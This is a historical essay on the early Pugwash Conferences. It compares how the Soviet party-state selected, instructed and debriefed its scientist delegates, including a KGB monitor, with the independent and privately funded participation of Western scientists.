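# State-selected Soviet delegations and independent Western scientists at Pugwash

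## Pugwash and the Soviet Academy of Sciences

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, or Pugwash, are private international meetings at which scientists and other specialists discuss nuclear weapons and security. They are named after a village in Nova Scotia, Canada. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met there from 7 to 10 July 1957, in a house owned by Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman who paid for the event. According to McMaster University Library's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, seven were American, three were Soviet, and the others came from Japan, Britain, Canada, Australia, Austria, China, France and Poland. Joseph Rotblat, a British physicist who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb, helped organise the meeting. In *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001), he recalled that the organisers had thought it would probably break up in disagreement.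 It ended with a joint statement and a decision to carry on. Pugwash and Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

Four people traveled from Moscow. Aleksandr Topchiev, a chemist, was chief scientific secretary of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Dmitri Skobeltsyn directed the Lebedev Institute of Physics, and Aleksandr Kuzin was a biophysicist. The fourth, Vladimir Pavlichenko, came as translator and was also monitoring the meeting for the KGB, the Soviet security service. Anne Eaton, who was in the house, described him as a plump, smiling young man who showed people snapshots of his wife and children, and she took him for Topchiev's secretary. The Russian outlet Scientific Russia gives his title as assistant chief scientific secretary of the Academy's governing board.

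Historians differ over whether to count the aide as one of the Soviet scientists. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, count four Soviets among the 22 scientists. Fabian Lüscher, whose chapter in the same volume draws on the records of the Soviet Pugwash committee and reports the KGB's role, lists three scientists and an aide. The statement that Pugwash (1957) issued at the close of the conference names the three Soviet scientists but not the aide.

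### The Manifesto and the missing Soviet signature

The meeting grew out of an appeal that the philosopher Bertrand Russell read to the press in London on 9 July 1955. An American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in March 1954 had showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive dust. Russell warned of nuclear war on BBC radio that December, then sought signatures from eminent scientists on both the left and right. Eleven people signed, including Albert Einstein, who did so days before he died.

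*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race. It argued that prohibiting the bombs would help as a first step but would not solve the problem, because both sides would start making them again as soon as war broke out. It therefore called on governments to give up war as a way of settling disputes, and on scientists to meet to assess the danger. The signatories wrote that they were speaking "not as members of this or that nation, continent or creed".

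Russell had wanted a Soviet signatory. In *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement*, Einstein (1955) approved Russell's list of fifteen people to approach, which included Skobeltsyn. Geoffrey Roberts, another contributor to Kraft and Sachse, has traced what happened to the invitation. Russell sent Skobeltsyn a draft dated 5 April, but Skobeltsyn saw it only after he returned from Paris on 7 June. He drafted a friendly reply and submitted it on 25 June to the party leadership, which accepted it. Skobeltsyn thought he could secure the necessary signatures if Russell amended the text to say that states must settle all their disputes peacefully, and he suggested that the signatories meet to agree the wording. Russell launched the Manifesto two weeks later without any such meeting.

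Lüscher offers this only as part of the explanation, and the Manifesto itself was probably awkward in Moscow. It treated the prohibition of nuclear weapons, which Soviet policy called for, as secondary, and it warned of universal death. Georgy Malenkov, the Soviet premier, had said in March 1954 that a new world war would mean the end of world civilisation. His rivals attacked the remark as defeatist, and he lost his post early in 1955.

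Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist and communist, had more freedom than Soviet academicians, even though he was president of the World Peace Council, a campaign body that Moscow largely funded. In January 1955 he repeated Malenkov's point in a speech. Moscow ordered its representatives to get him to withdraw it, but he refused. He also had reservations about Russell's draft of the Manifesto, which a colleague of his settled in London two days before the launch by having Russell add a couple of qualifying notes. A Soviet academician, by contrast, needed the party leadership to clear a letter about the Manifesto.

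### Attending as an individual

Within days of the launch, Eaton offered to pay for a conference, but the organisers first planned one in India for the winter of 1956–57. Rotblat remembered that the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising prevented it. Eric Burhop, a left-wing physicist in London who did much of the organising, wrote in a letter at the time that the main reason was lack of money.

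A larger disagreement is about who deserves the credit for Pugwash. Rotblat gave it to Russell. Roberts argues that the idea of a conference was Joliot-Curie's, and that Pugwash might never have happened without him and the World Federation of Scientific Workers, a left-wing body of which he was also president. The documents Roberts quotes make this persuasive. They also show why the organisers kept the connection quiet. Western critics were ready to call any such meeting a Soviet front, and the organisers needed Americans to come. Rotblat would not take £500 from the Federation. Burhop went to Nova Scotia as support staff and kept his name off the statement so that the British group would not look too left-wing.

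Pugwash also adopted the principle that people attend as individuals. It had no written constitution in its early decades, but by Rotblat's account participants came from the beginning by personal invitation and "represent no one but themselves". Meetings were closed to the media. Rotblat believed that these arrangements let people exchange ideas more freely than delegates at official negotiations usually can. The wording has changed little since. British Pugwash (2025) describes experts who take part "as individuals and not as representatives of any government", and the charter adopted in April 2026 has them meeting "in their personal capacities" (Pugwash, 2026).

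Meetings of this kind are now called track II dialogues, in which people who do not officially represent their governments discuss policy. When officials join in, the talks are usually called track 1.5. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) treats Pugwash as an early forum for track II diplomacy. In December 1957, Pugwash's members decided to hold two sorts of meeting, one for scientists to clarify their own thinking and a smaller one aimed mainly at influencing governments.

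The Continuing Committee, which ran Pugwash and decided invitations in its early years, took this decision. Its five members were Russell, Rotblat and the physicist Cecil Powell from Britain, the journal editor Eugene Rabinowitch from the United States, and Skobeltsyn. The rule of personal invitation was already under some strain. BRACERS's *Record Detail for 117175* (2010), an entry in the catalogue of Russell's archive, summarises a letter about the next conference that Skobeltsyn sent Rotblat in January 1958. Skobeltsyn said he had consulted his colleagues, and they thought it best to limit Soviet participation to three candidates: Topchiev, the physicist Nikolai Bogolubov and himself.

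### The Academy, the party and the foreign ministry

The Academy of Sciences, the state body that employed the leading Soviet scientists, was responsible for Soviet participation in Pugwash. Its governing board was called the Presidium. The Central Committee, the leading body of the Communist Party, also had a Presidium, which held the real power in the country. The Soviet Union was a party-state, in which one ruling party controlled the institutions of government, so the Academy's Presidium answered to the party's.

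In August 1955, a group of parliamentarians who favoured world government held a conference in London to discuss the Manifesto. Lüscher writes that an Academy vice-president and a deputy foreign minister initiated the Soviet delegation. The Central Committee's Presidium endorsed their list without objection, and four members of the Academy went. The party approved the four who travelled to Nova Scotia in 1957 in the same way.

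Instructions also came from the top. Within about three weeks of the first Pugwash meeting, the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Central Committee that scientists in many countries were turning against nuclear tests, and proposed using this to reinforce the Soviet demand for disarmament. On 2 August 1957 the Central Committee ordered extensive press coverage of Pugwash and a large scientific conference in Moscow, which the scientists who had been to Canada were to promote among their Western acquaintances. By 13 August, 198 Soviet scientists had signed a statement supporting their government's latest proposal for a pause in testing. On 6 September more than 2,000 scientists and scholars assembled in the House of Unions. A Western government could not have organized such a response in five weeks, and would not have known whom to ask to arrange it.

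Topchiev often carried business between the two Presidiums. He had been a party member since 1932 and a deputy minister for higher education, and he reported on his trips to the Central Committee or directly to Nikita Khrushchev, the party's leader. But the Academy did more than relay party business. Rotblat thought its leaders cared a good deal about prestige and used their considerable influence to get their best scientists to Pugwash so that the Soviet side would not look inferior.

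A Soviet scientist could not decide on his own to accept a foreign invitation. In Stalin's last years the state had forbidden contact with foreigners except through a few channels, including the communist-led peace movement. It allowed more contact after Stalin's death in 1953, but da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov, in *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain*, observe that these contacts soon took on "an official and strategic character". One effect was delay. In October 1956 Burhop was uneasy that no Soviet scientist had given a definite reply about the meeting in India. In May 1957, two months before the conference at Pugwash, he telegraphed Moscow to ask for names.

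The party also monitored its scientists at home. The Bukovsky Archive's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (2017) reproduces a report on Lev Landau, a physicist and member of the Academy, which the head of the KGB sent to the Central Committee in December 1957 at the Committee's request. The sixteen-sheet report covers Landau's admiration for the Hungarian insurgents and his remarks, going back ten years, about "Bolshevik fascism". Anyone choosing scientists to send abroad could draw on such reports.

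Professors at British and American universities could ordinarily answer a letter from Russell without a ministry's approval, and they spoke only for themselves. Western governments did sometimes interfere. Britain revoked Burhop's passport in 1952 on the eve of a visit to the Soviet Union, and until 1962 he needed Foreign Office permission to travel to communist countries. But these restrictions were imposed on one man with known sympathies, whereas the Soviet procedure applied to everyone.

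### A ban with inspectors or without

In the nuclear dispute of these years, Moscow wanted a ban without foreign inspectors on its soil, but Washington insisted on them.

Each side's position on disarmament suited its military strengths. Andrew Bone (2001), in *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s*, points out that the United States had the stronger nuclear arsenal and insisted on inspection and control before any disarmament, while the Soviet Union had more manpower and wanted prohibition first. In an unpublished paper from the end of 1955, Russell wrote that renouncing nuclear weapons would be a large military gain for the Russians, with their bigger army close to Western Europe, and that he could think of no equal compensation they would ever agree to. The deadlock went back to 1946, when Moscow rejected an American plan for international control of atomic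 energy. Moscow offered a milder form of inspection the next year, but little came of it.

From 1958 the argument narrowed to a test ban, an agreement to stop nuclear test explosions. A ban would have left existing weapons alone, but each side would still want to know that the other had really stopped. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it was halting them. The United States and Britain went ahead with a series they had already planned. Experts from the three countries met in Geneva that summer to work out the technical side of a ban. Khrushchev ended the Soviet halt at the end of September. Formal negotiations opened on 31 October and soon stalled, although all three countries suspended testing from November 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in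 space and under water, but not underground, where they were hardest to detect from another country.

The scientists at the first conference had avoided the question of inspectors. The main text of their statement calls for "an adequate control system" but does not mention inspectors. The signatories explained that they had tried not to sharpen differences between nations, for example by dwelling on "technical considerations unwelcome to one or other" of the two blocs. This tact probably made a unanimous text possible, but whether inspectors were needed was partly a technical question, and the signatories claimed special competence in such questions.

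### Three questions about an unequal meeting

The Soviet scientists at Pugwash were delegates chosen and instructed by their state, whereas the Western scientists took part as individuals.

It could be hard for Western scientists to tell whether Soviet delegates were speaking freely and truthfully. In October 1956 Topchiev visited Russell in Wales to discuss the planned conference, and Russell asked him what he thought of the uprising in Hungary. According to Topchiev's notes, which Lüscher found in the Academy's archive, he replied that it was hard to give a correct account because he could get no Soviet newspapers there and the English ones contradicted each other. The uprising was only two days old, so the answer may have been honest, but it was also the safest one he could have given, and Russell had little means of telling whether he meant it.

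Soviet and Western scientists differed in what they could commit to. At that same meeting, Topchiev would not commit himself even on whether Soviet scientists would attend. A Western professor could promise on the spot to attend, but could not commit a government to anything.

Rotblat attributed the 1957 agreement to scientific training and the participants' faith in one another's integrity, which suggests that either side might have persuaded the other. But a few weeks later, Gromyko was looking for support for a position that Moscow already held.

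## How Moscow chose, instructed and debriefed its delegates

Soviet delegations to Pugwash went through much the same steps each time. Somebody proposed names, and the party cleared them. The delegates then received written directives and reported in writing when they got home. The newspapers printed what the leadership found useful. This process is clearest for two conferences in 1958, the second, held at Lac Beauport in Quebec in the spring, and the third, held in Kitzbühel and Vienna in September. In *Party, Peers, Publicity*, Lüscher (2020) studies both using the files of the Soviet Pugwash committee, which earlier historians had hardly used.

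### Clearing the names

In 1955 the Central Committee's Presidium decided that the Central Committee should consider every delegation entering or leaving the country. *The USSR Academy of Sciences and Soviet Scientific Diplomacy* (Tikhonov, 2026) describes how this worked for the Academy, which had itself submitted proposals for regulating foreign travel. Central Committee departments examined a delegation's members and aims, and then either the Presidium or the Secretariat, which ran the party from day to day, gave approval. The Secretariat usually gave it until 1954, the Presidium mostly did from 1954 to 1957, and after that the Secretariat did again. Tikhonov notes that nobody has yet compiled full statistics on these decisions, but he thinks the top leaders handed the work back because there was too much of it. Foreign trips by Academy staff increased fivefold between 1954 and 1956.

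The delegations to London in 1955 and Nova Scotia in 1957 therefore went before the country's most powerful men, but the choice of delegates for London still looks fairly casual. Topchiev led the group, which included Kuzin, the theoretical physicist Moisei Markov and the criminologist Sergei Golunsky. Skobeltsyn, whom Russell had asked to sign the Manifesto, had to attend a United Nations committee at the same time. Topchiev, Markov and Kuzin were on their way to Geneva for a large conference on peaceful atomic energy, so London was a convenient stop, and their arrival came as a surprise. Rank and travel plans seem to have mattered at least as much as the delegates' views on disarmament.

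Skobeltsyn's letter of January 1958 named three candidates for Lac Beauport, including Bogolubov, but the five people who attended that spring were Topchiev, Skobeltsyn, Kuzin, the geochemist Aleksandr Vinogradov, and Pavlichenko. It is unclear why Bogolubov dropped out or who added the others. If Tikhonov's pattern held, the Secretariat would have approved this delegation.

Less eminent scientists had more paperwork, and their local party and administrative offices had a large say. An Academy employee who wanted to go abroad as a "scientific tourist" needed a letter from the Academy to the Central Committee's science department, a justification for the trip, a character reference listing earlier journeys, and certificates with photographs. In 1959 the Academy moved some of the work to its institutes. Each set up a commission chaired by its director or a deputy, with several leading scientists,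 one party representative and one trade union representative. Tikhonov doubts that this gave anyone more freedom, since scientists had to collect more approvals.

The Academy had little discretion even in small matters. When the International Mathematical Union raised its dues by half in 1963, the Academy's president, Mstislav Keldysh, had to ask the Central Committee for about $260 more in foreign currency, and the foreign and finance ministries then had to agree. It therefore seems very unlikely that the Academy chose by itself who should discuss hydrogen bombs with Americans.

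### Topchiev and Pavlichenko

Topchiev led the Soviet Pugwash group until he died in December 1962. He had become a professor of organic chemistry in Moscow in 1938, but by the 1950s he was mainly an administrator, and he became a vice-president of the Academy. Lüscher quotes the historian Alexander Vucinich, who wrote that in the early 1950s Topchiev "acquired the job of protecting, coordinating, and implementing Stalinist designs" for Soviet science.

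Topchiev adapted quickly when the policy changed. In a radio talk in January 1955, a year in which the Soviet Union exploded six nuclear bombs, he said that Soviet scientists considered it their "sacred duty" to fight for the peaceful use of atomic energy. He used the phrase again in *Pravda*, the party newspaper, after the first Pugwash conference. In April 1956 he gave an interview full of goodwill towards British scientists, though he had little choice because Khrushchev was visiting Britain at the time.

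Between conferences, Topchiev used his Pugwash acquaintances for the government's purposes. After Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May 1960, he wrote to Rabinowitch to protest against the flight. He sent copies to the other members of the Continuing Committee and encouraged them to publicly criticize American policy. Rabinowitch replied that everyone was very unhappy about the setback to relations, and called the aircraft an "observation plane". Topchiev also carried messages to Moscow, including proposals for Khrushchev from the American physicist Leo Szilard.

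Pavlichenko was 33 or 34 when he went to Nova Scotia, and he also went to Lac Beauport. His official post, assistant chief scientific secretary, suggests that he worked under Topchiev in Moscow as well as on these trips. The Academy's archive holds Topchiev's reports on the conferences. Whatever Pavlichenko wrote for the KGB would be held elsewhere, so historians have only the Academy's side of the debriefing.

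The other scientists may also have had such duties. A wartime decree of June 1943 required scientists who went abroad for the Academy to assist the intelligence services. Tikhonov finds it hard to say how much they actually helped, but the authorities certainly expected them to study foreign technology and observe how foreign laboratories and factories worked.

Pavlichenko was also one of the first Soviet historians of Pugwash. With Vladimir Buzuev he published *Pugwash Is Peace* in 1960 and *Scientists Warn* in 1964, and Lüscher cites the second for Topchiev's career. He kept up the connection for decades, and in September 1986 he visited the Pugwash office in Geneva while in the city for arms negotiations. In a letter to the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, Pugwash (1986) reported that Pavlichenko had asked about Meselson's trip to Moscow and stressed that he and a man named Chervov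 had arranged it "using separate channels".

### Twelve pages for Lac Beauport

The directives for Lac Beauport ran to twelve pages and were meant to cover almost any situation. The delegation's main task was to "mobilize scientists to fight for the ban of atomic and hydrogen weapons" and for an end to tests. The delegates were to open with a statement on the state of disarmament and then present the government's proposals as their own.

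The statement was to draw the conference's attention to Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union had launched on 4 October 1957. According to the directives, Sputnik had opened a new era in which mankind faced a choice: "either peaceful coexistence and comprehensive cooperation, or devastating atomic and thermonuclear war". Everyone at Lac Beauport would have understood that a rocket able to put a satellite into orbit could, in principle, carry a warhead to North America. The Soviet Union had very little ability to strike the United States in this way for years afterwards, but Sputnik allowed Soviet delegates to ask for disarmament from what looked like a position of strength.

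The directives also told delegates to warn that fallout from weapons tests could cause cancer, leukaemia and genetic damage. But they were to "proceed from the point" that neither fissionable material for peaceful uses nor civilian nuclear installations endangered health. Lüscher points out that this left no room for accidents or the problem of radioactive waste. The delegates had to treat the matter as settled, although Soviet research on low doses of radiation was only beginning and scientists everywhere disagreed about their effects. The previous September, a tank of waste had exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals, which the Soviet state kept secret. Mayak served the weapons programme, so the accident did not strictly contradict the directives, but it showed that nuclear installations could be dangerous.

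The directives for Topchiev's delegation to the 1958 Kitzbühel conference in Austria went well beyond nuclear weapons. American troops had landed in Lebanon that July, and the first page included an instruction to get the conference to condemn "the unprovoked operations of the USA and England" in the Middle East as armed aggression that brought the world to the edge of atomic war. The delegates were also to make propaganda for Soviet achievements in science and technology. Two years earlier, according to Topchiev's own notes, Russell had told him in Wales that the scientists would leave disputed political questions and political demands off the agenda because they wanted unanimous resolutions.

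The directives for the fourth conference, held in Baden near Vienna in the summer of 1959, concerned the test ban, on which official negotiations in Geneva had stalled by then. Delegates were to insist on ending all tests permanently and as soon as possible, and to "dismantle the unjustified objections and reservations" of the Americans and the British. The objections listed in the directives were that control measures were not effective enough and that underground and high-altitude explosions posed special problems.

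This instruction limited scientific discussion more than the one on the Middle East. A physicist could read out a paragraph about Lebanon and then return to physics. How well instruments could detect an underground explosion was a technical question of the sort Pugwash existed to discuss, but the Baden directives gave Soviet delegates their answer before anyone had presented a paper. A delegate who thought the Americans were partly right about underground tests would have had to break his instructions to say so.

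Rotblat described the discussions at Baden as "very heated", with "some mutual accusation" between Americans and Soviets over the deadlock in Geneva. Lüscher finds this unsurprising given the Soviet directives. The directives probably contributed, but the Americans, who had none, also made accusations.

The directives show what Moscow wanted, but Lüscher warns that they reveal little about how much freedom the delegates had. Soviet scientists of all kinds received such briefings before conferences abroad, and many apparently took little notice of them. The State Committee for Cultural Relations, a government body set up in 1957 to manage foreign contacts, complained to the Central Committee that scientists were passive at international meetings, showed little interest in foreign production methods and often failed to hand in reports. It was especially critical of people from the Academy,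 although Tikhonov suggests that this may only be because they travelled so much. Pugwash delegates had less chance to be slack because there were few of them, the leadership cared about the subject, and a KGB man sat with them at the first two conferences.

### The Academy's heading and the party's line

The documents for Lac Beauport, Kitzbühel and Baden all bear the heading of the Academy's Presidium. Lüscher gives these headings in his footnotes, but in his text he usually calls the documents the party's directives. According to his chapter's abstract, the Presidium usually issued them, with instructions for participants to push the party line.

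Officials at the Academy most likely drafted the delegates' instructions from current foreign policy, and the party's departments then approved or corrected them. The 1955 rule required the Central Committee's staff to approve a delegation's aims as well as its members, so the Academy could hardly have issued instructions on the Middle East without the party's agreement. No one has identified the individual drafters.

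If the Academy did draft the directives for Lac Beauport and Kitzbühel, Topchiev may well have helped write his own instructions. He was the Academy's chief scientific secretary and managed the business of the governing board that sent them to him. This would fit with what happened in 1964, when the party wanted scientists to do more for Soviet propaganda abroad and the Academy itself proposed stricter briefings for delegates.

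The Academy's name on the documents also had some practical value. Tikhonov describes a kind of "proxy diplomacy", in which Moscow worked through institutions that were formally independent of the party and the government. Foreign scientists preferred to deal with the Academy because it had a great reputation and seemed somewhat removed from power. By Tikhonov's account, the Academy nearly always worked with a powerful party or state body rather than as an independent actor, and the Central Committee gave the Academy's proposals more weight when a ministry or one of the Committee's own departments supported them.

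### Khrushchev's telegram

Khrushchev once told the British physicist John Cockcroft that the language of scientists seemed to do more for mutual understanding than that of diplomats, who often thought one thing and said another. Topchiev read out a telegram of welcome from Khrushchev during the opening programme at Kitzbühel.

On 10 October 1958, Topchiev told the Academy's Presidium that the audience had applauded the telegram, but that some Western scientists took it as proof that their Soviet colleagues merely "repeated the position of the Soviet government". He said his delegation had challenged this view and persuaded the Westerners to see the telegram as "colorful evidence of the influence Soviet scientists have on governmental practice".

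The only evidence that anyone changed his mind is Topchiev's word. His argument was also convenient, because if scientists and government always agree in public, an outsider cannot tell which is following the other. But he deserves credit for passing on the criticism when he could have reported only the applause.

The conference closed in Vienna with a declaration that was read to an audience of 10,000. The scientists agreed that nuclear weapons endangered mankind and used up resources that should go to peaceful research. Topchiev, who had good reason to present the text as a victory, told the Academy that it had caused serious disagreement and that the Soviet point of view had prevailed against strong opposition. The points of agreement were close to what Soviet newspapers printed about disarmament, but a Western scientist could accept them without conceding anything about inspectors. Khrushchev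 ended the Soviet halt in testing ten days after the conference closed, before Topchiev gave this report.

### Two accounts of the Moscow conference

In October 1959 Topchiev proposed to the Central Committee that Pugwash meet in Moscow the following year, adding that this would be "politically advantageous for us". The Central Committee agreed, and after two postponements the conference opened on 27 November 1960. It was the first Pugwash conference in the Eastern bloc.

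The Soviet delegation was by far the largest yet. It included Anatoly Aleksandrov, director of the Institute of Atomic Energy; the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev; and the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa. Kapitsa had written to Khrushchev in 1955 that, under peaceful coexistence, the level of a country's science bore on its international influence. Another member, Vasily Emelyanov, was a senior government official who chaired the State Committee on the Use of Atomic Energy, though like the other delegates he nominally attended as an individual.

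According to the official statement of the conference, discussions had "proceeded in a cordial and constructive atmosphere". But in its own report, from December 1960, the Soviet delegation said that arguments with the Americans, and accusations by them, had shaped the conference from the start. It blamed several people, including the biochemist Paul Doty, who it said had provoked one dispute after another.

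The confidential report is not a reliable guide to how bad the quarrels in Moscow were or who started them. Lüscher writes that it disclosed arguments that the public statement glossed over. But its readers would decide whether these scientists travelled again and whether the Soviet Union stayed in Pugwash. They wanted to know that the delegates had followed their directives and defended government policy, and a quarrel with the Americans was good evidence of this. The public statement was meant to help Pugwash survive, which was a good reason to describe everyone as cordial. There were probably real quarrels, since Rotblat admitted to them at Baden even though he had an interest in playing them down.

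Soviet scientists could not report only quarrels, however, because someone in Moscow might then have asked why they should go back. Topchiev had already balanced disagreement with agreement when he addressed the Academy's Presidium on 9 August 1957, after the first conference. He mentioned fierce disagreements on political questions, chiefly between the Americans and the Soviets, without going into detail, and concluded that scientists from different systems could "find a common language" on the vital interests of mankind. By mentioning the disagreements, he reassured his listeners that he had given nothing away, and he used the common language to argue for another conference.

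Lüscher calls this way of writing "speaking bolshevik", the historian Stephen Kotkin's phrase for how people under Stalin showed loyalty by using the party's vocabulary. Academicians in general were skilled at it. Tikhonov quotes a memorandum of August 1955 in which the Academy's Presidium asked to hold an international congress of historians in Moscow, which the city did not get until 1970. The Presidium promised that Soviet historians would seize the initiative from their foreign colleagues and also serve the country's foreign policy. The memorandum shows how academicians used political arguments to ask for things they wanted for their own reasons. Topchiev's "politically advantageous for us" is the same kind of argument, so it does not prove that political advantage was all he cared about.

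The reports are therefore weak evidence of what delegates said in formal sessions, and even weaker evidence of what they said informally. A delegate who had privately admitted that the Americans had a point would have been foolish to report it. Lüscher concedes that there is little evidence about informal talks, which makes it difficult to judge how well the party's controls worked. Pavlichenko's presence must have limited outright fabrication, since Topchiev could not know what Pavlichenko would tell the KGB.

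In the same report, the delegation described a smaller meeting after the conference, where Soviet and American participants unofficially discussed disarmament. This was the first session of what became the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, or SADS. The delegates called the talks candid and clearly valued them. They also assured the party that they had kept to its line, and said the Americans had been politically biased. Emelyanov and the geophysicist Evgeny Fedorov worried that the American government and press would obstruct such contacts in future.

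### Pugwash in the Soviet press

Moscow used Pugwash most energetically in the summer of 1957. Gromyko justified his proposal to the Central Committee by citing the great influence that the "authoritative opinion of scientists" had on the public. The Committee decided what to do with the conference and gave its orders a week before Topchiev delivered the delegation's formal report to the Academy's Presidium.

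The first result was the statement with 198 signatures. The archive copy is dated 3 August, one day after the Central Committee's decision, and the government newspaper *Izvestiia* published the text ten days later. The statement called Pugwash a positive step and backed a halt to tests without inspection, although the scientists in Nova Scotia had asked for a system of control. A Soviet reader could easily have concluded that an international conference of scientists had fully endorsed the Soviet position.

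On 16 August *Pravda* carried an article by Topchiev on the danger of atomic war, and *Izvestiia* carried an almost identical one by Skobeltsyn. Both men presented Soviet scientists as a single body that stood beside the party, but they were careful not to increase tension with the American scientists, whom they expected to meet again.

At the Moscow meeting of 6 September, Nikolai Semenov, who had won the Nobel Prize in chemistry the year before, said Soviet scientists were happy that their government "stands on the same point of view as we do" on atomic weapons and tests. The resolution that the newspapers printed the next day also referred proudly to the country's first successful tests of intercontinental missiles in August, suggesting that Soviet scientists wanted peace but would compete if they had to. A year later, Topchiev explained the telegram in much the same way as Semenov had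 described the scientists' position, as a view they held and the government happened to share.

Some of this worked abroad. Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, published an optimistic summary of the Soviet press reaction to Pugwash that November. He could hardly have known of the Central Committee's decision behind the articles.

By 1960 the authorities made more modest use of the press and took more interest in the visitors. In *The 1960 Pugwash Conference in Moscow in the Context of the Soviet Union's Cultural Diplomacy*, Petrova (2025) examines the preparations for the conference and its coverage. She finds that the hosts regarded many of the foreign scientists as opinion leaders who would see the Soviet Union's peaceful intentions for themselves and describe them at home. The Soviet delegation's theses, above all general and complete disarmament and an end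 to nuclear tests, fully matched the guidelines the party had given it. The delegation's own account agrees, and Petrova used office documents as well as the press, so the claim of loyalty seems to have been accurate on this point.

Petrova calls the coverage in the central newspapers modest. It dealt mainly with Cyrus Eaton's arrival and with Pugwash's approval of Soviet successes in space. Lüscher, who speaks of a press campaign, notes that the conference reached the front page of *Izvestiia*, which printed a piece under Khrushchev's name on 28 November. Both can be right if the newspapers gave the opening a prominent place and then said little about the discussions. Eaton was a more newsworthy subject than the discussions, as a capitalist on friendly terms with Khrushchev who won the International Lenin Peace Prize that year. Aleksandr Shveitser, who interpreted at many Pugwash conferences,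 recalled that Soviet leaders did not take Eaton's offers to mediate between the superpowers very seriously but were glad of the publicity.

### After Topchiev

Vladimir Kirillin, a physicist and party official, took over the Soviet Pugwash group after Topchiev's death and passed it on in 1964 to another physicist, Mikhail Millionshchikov. According to Lüscher, the group's members then found more and more ways to set their own agendas and strengthen their contacts with foreign colleagues.

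The rules for Soviet scientists in general tightened in 1964. A Central Committee decree of December 1963 had already given the State Committee for Cultural Relations control over how organisations selected, prepared and briefed their delegations. On 28 May 1964 the Central Committee held a meeting on how to make more use of international organisations for propaganda. The Academy offered to brief its delegates more thoroughly and to give them specific tasks, such as speaking to the foreign press or promoting particular points from the conference platform. It also offered to work more closely with Soviet embassies and to lobby for Soviet scientists to hold senior posts in international bodies. In return it asked for a simpler clearance procedure, because delegations were arriving late at conferences or missing them. Tikhonov regards this as a turning point, after which the state was no longer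 content for Soviet science to make a good impression abroad and expected each scientist to be a disciplined agent of its foreign policy.

Tikhonov and Lüscher write about different groups of people. The new rules were meant for the growing number of Academy staff who went abroad, about 1,600 in 1959 and about 4,200 in 1970. Pugwash involved a few senior men whom the leadership already knew, and they could well have gained some latitude while everyone else lost it. However, Lüscher's archival study stops in 1960, so his brief remark about the later period needs support from other evidence.

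A draft memorandum from Millionshchikov's papers suggests that the group's position remained conditional. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) cites the memorandum, which Millionshchikov addressed to the Academy's Presidium on 24 September 1972. It reviewed fifteen years of Pugwash, and Matthew Evangelista describes it as an attempt to justify continued government support.

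## How Western participants were invited and matched to the Soviet side

Western scientists usually came to Pugwash because someone already involved had recommended them. *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes how the Continuing Committee decided on invitations, often based on word-of-mouth recommendations. Its members exchanged opinions of possible newcomers in letters, on the phone and at scientific meetings. Pugwash had no formal membership, and attending one conference did not entitle anyone to attend the next.

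National groups gradually took over much of the search for participants, and ten of them existed by 1962. The Committee invited about 60 people to the conference at Udaipur, India, in early 1964, most of them on a national group's recommendation (Pugwash, 1963). The American group was a committee of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private learned society. Its chairman, Bernard Feld, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), arranged American participation and raised the money for it.

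### Private money and the freedom to refuse

Eaton would pay for the first conference only if it met at his house in Pugwash, and the Greek shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis would pay only if it met in Monte Carlo. Sachse (2020) writes in *Patronage Impossible* that Russell's circle found both conditions unacceptable and returned to Eaton only after the plan to meet in India had failed.

Eaton then paid for the first two conferences alone. Austrian public money made possible the third, at Kitzbühel and Vienna, but the Americans still had to raise money for their fares. About a dozen donors gave $24,000, including $10,000 from Eaton. The organisers held the 1959 conference at Baden without his money and with much less help from his office. Rotblat thought it was less effective than earlier ones, probably because it lacked proper organisation. In August 1959 the organisers returned to Nova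 Scotia as Eaton's guests.

In 1963 the Continuing Committee recommended that the American and Soviet groups each give $8,000 a year to the central office in London. The American group had to persuade donors to fund its share, and many foundations were wary of anything that looked left-wing.

Western scientists could also ignore Pugwash, and most did. After the Kitzbühel conference, Eaton's office sent about 35,000 scientists worldwide a questionnaire on what Pugwash should do next. In the Soviet Union, where the Academy of Sciences organised the survey, 83 per cent of 5,000 recipients replied, compared with only about 20 per cent in Western countries. Rotblat sent British scientists a second questionnaire asking why they had not answered the first, and 90 per cent replied. Most often, they said they had mislaid the form, but almost as many said they did not want to get involved in anything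 political. Overall, 48 per cent favoured Pugwash, 27 per cent opposed it and the rest were indifferent.

The Soviet response rate probably reflects the Academy's efficiency more than its scientists' enthusiasm. An overwhelming majority of the Soviet scientists wanted large open meetings to influence public opinion, as did their leaders, whereas most of the Westerners who replied preferred small conferences or study groups on particular problems.

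### What independence gave and what it lacked

Western participants arrived without directives and often without much of a plan. Four Harvard professors went to the Moscow conference of 1960, and two of them spoke to the student newspaper before they left. The economist Thomas Schelling expected a "candid, rather private affair" with mostly round-table discussions, and told Woodroe, in *Four Professors Go to Parley In U.S.S.R*, that nobody would settle a specific agenda until they got there. The Soviet delegation came with theses that matched the party's guidelines.

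Westerners could also oppose their own governments, which the directives for Baden had not allowed Soviet delegates to do. At Karlovy Vary in Czechoslovakia in 1964, one working group unanimously rejected an American proposal for a multilateral NATO force in Europe. The State Department complained that the conference had endorsed Soviet policy. Bentley Glass, an American geneticist on the Continuing Committee, told Feld that the Russians had not manipulated anybody and that Washington was overestimating American support for the force.

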